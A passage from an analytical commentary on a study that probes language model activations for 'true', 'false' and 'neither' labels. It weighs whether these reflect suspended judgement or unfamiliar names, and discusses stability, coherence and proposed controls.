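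| Claim | "Neither" score if it tracks suspension | "Neither" score if it tracks unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| This fair coin will land heads | High on Friedman's view, if the model is undecided | Low |
| Raising the minimum wage reduces employment | High, if the model is undecided | Low |
| Tiztoutine has more than 5,000 inhabitants | High, if the model is undecided | High |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | Depends on whether the model has an attitude to it | High |

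The training data contains only claims like the one in the bottom row, which is also the hardest to interpret. If a model can't connect "Jamoates" to anything, it may be more like Friedman's cavemen than like the reader who suspends judgement about the jury. Dies and colleagues accept that synthetic names do not cover every way a model might suspend judgement, and describe them as a controlled case of uncertainty about unfamiliar content.

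The label "neither" also differs from suspended belief because it describes the claim rather than the thinker's attitude. Friedman stresses that a person can be undecided without supposing that the claim lacks a truth value. Conversely, a geographer who is certain that Norminsk doesn't exist might call the sentence neither true nor false, despite having settled the question. A high "neither" score could reflect this kind of confident rejection.

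Leitgeb's test uses only claims that the thinker has not ruled out, so if a model treats Norminsk as nonexistent, the claim about it shouldn't be in the stability calculation. For Llama-3.1-8B, claims that the probe classified as "neither" make up 48% of the city claims used as *x*. Recalculating stability with only believed claims as *x* would show how much the "neither" claims affect the scores.

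### Coherence without belief

A good classifier could produce approximately coherent probabilities without detecting any beliefs. For example, a lookup table could give every correct label a probability of 1. If *P* is true and *x* is neither, the table would classify "Given *x*, *P*" as true, and all four inequalities would hold. They would also hold for every other combination of labels, giving a distance of zero, because the inequalities come from the same rule that Dies and colleagues used to label the training sentences.

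Their safeguards partly address this concern. No city, drug or word in the test set appears in the training set, so the probes can't succeed by memorising names. The main results on stability and coherence were similar in versions of the models without chat training, although the link with behaviour was weaker. A support vector machine also largely reproduced the results, but a mean-difference probe did so less well.

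Dies and colleagues also estimated the conditional probabilities from sentences of the form "*x* and *P*". The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81. But with the "and" sentences, stability was close to 1 in all three subjects, and the gap between cities and the other two subjects shrank. The calculation for those sentences leaves out probability assigned to "neither", whereas the main method counts it against the belief. Much of the instability in the main results may therefore come from beliefs moving towards "neither" rather than "false".

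These checks show that the findings don't depend entirely on one probe or one kind of sentence, but they don't establish that the probabilities are the model's credences. Dies and colleagues say that calibration cannot establish this. They use coherence as a standard to measure against and don't claim that the model literally follows a theory of belief.

Two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards also remain untested for this third value. Dies and colleagues trained separate probes for each subject, often at different layers, so their results don't show whether the model represents "neither" the same way across subjects. They didn't push activations towards "neither" to see whether the model uses that representation.

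A control with arbitrary labels would test the coherence result more directly. Researchers could call claims "true", "false" or "neither" according to the first letter of the city's name, label the "Given" sentences by the same rule as before, and train new probes. Nobody would describe the results as beliefs, so if these probes classified the claims about as well as the original ones and came equally close to coherence, approximate coherence would be evidence only of good classification.
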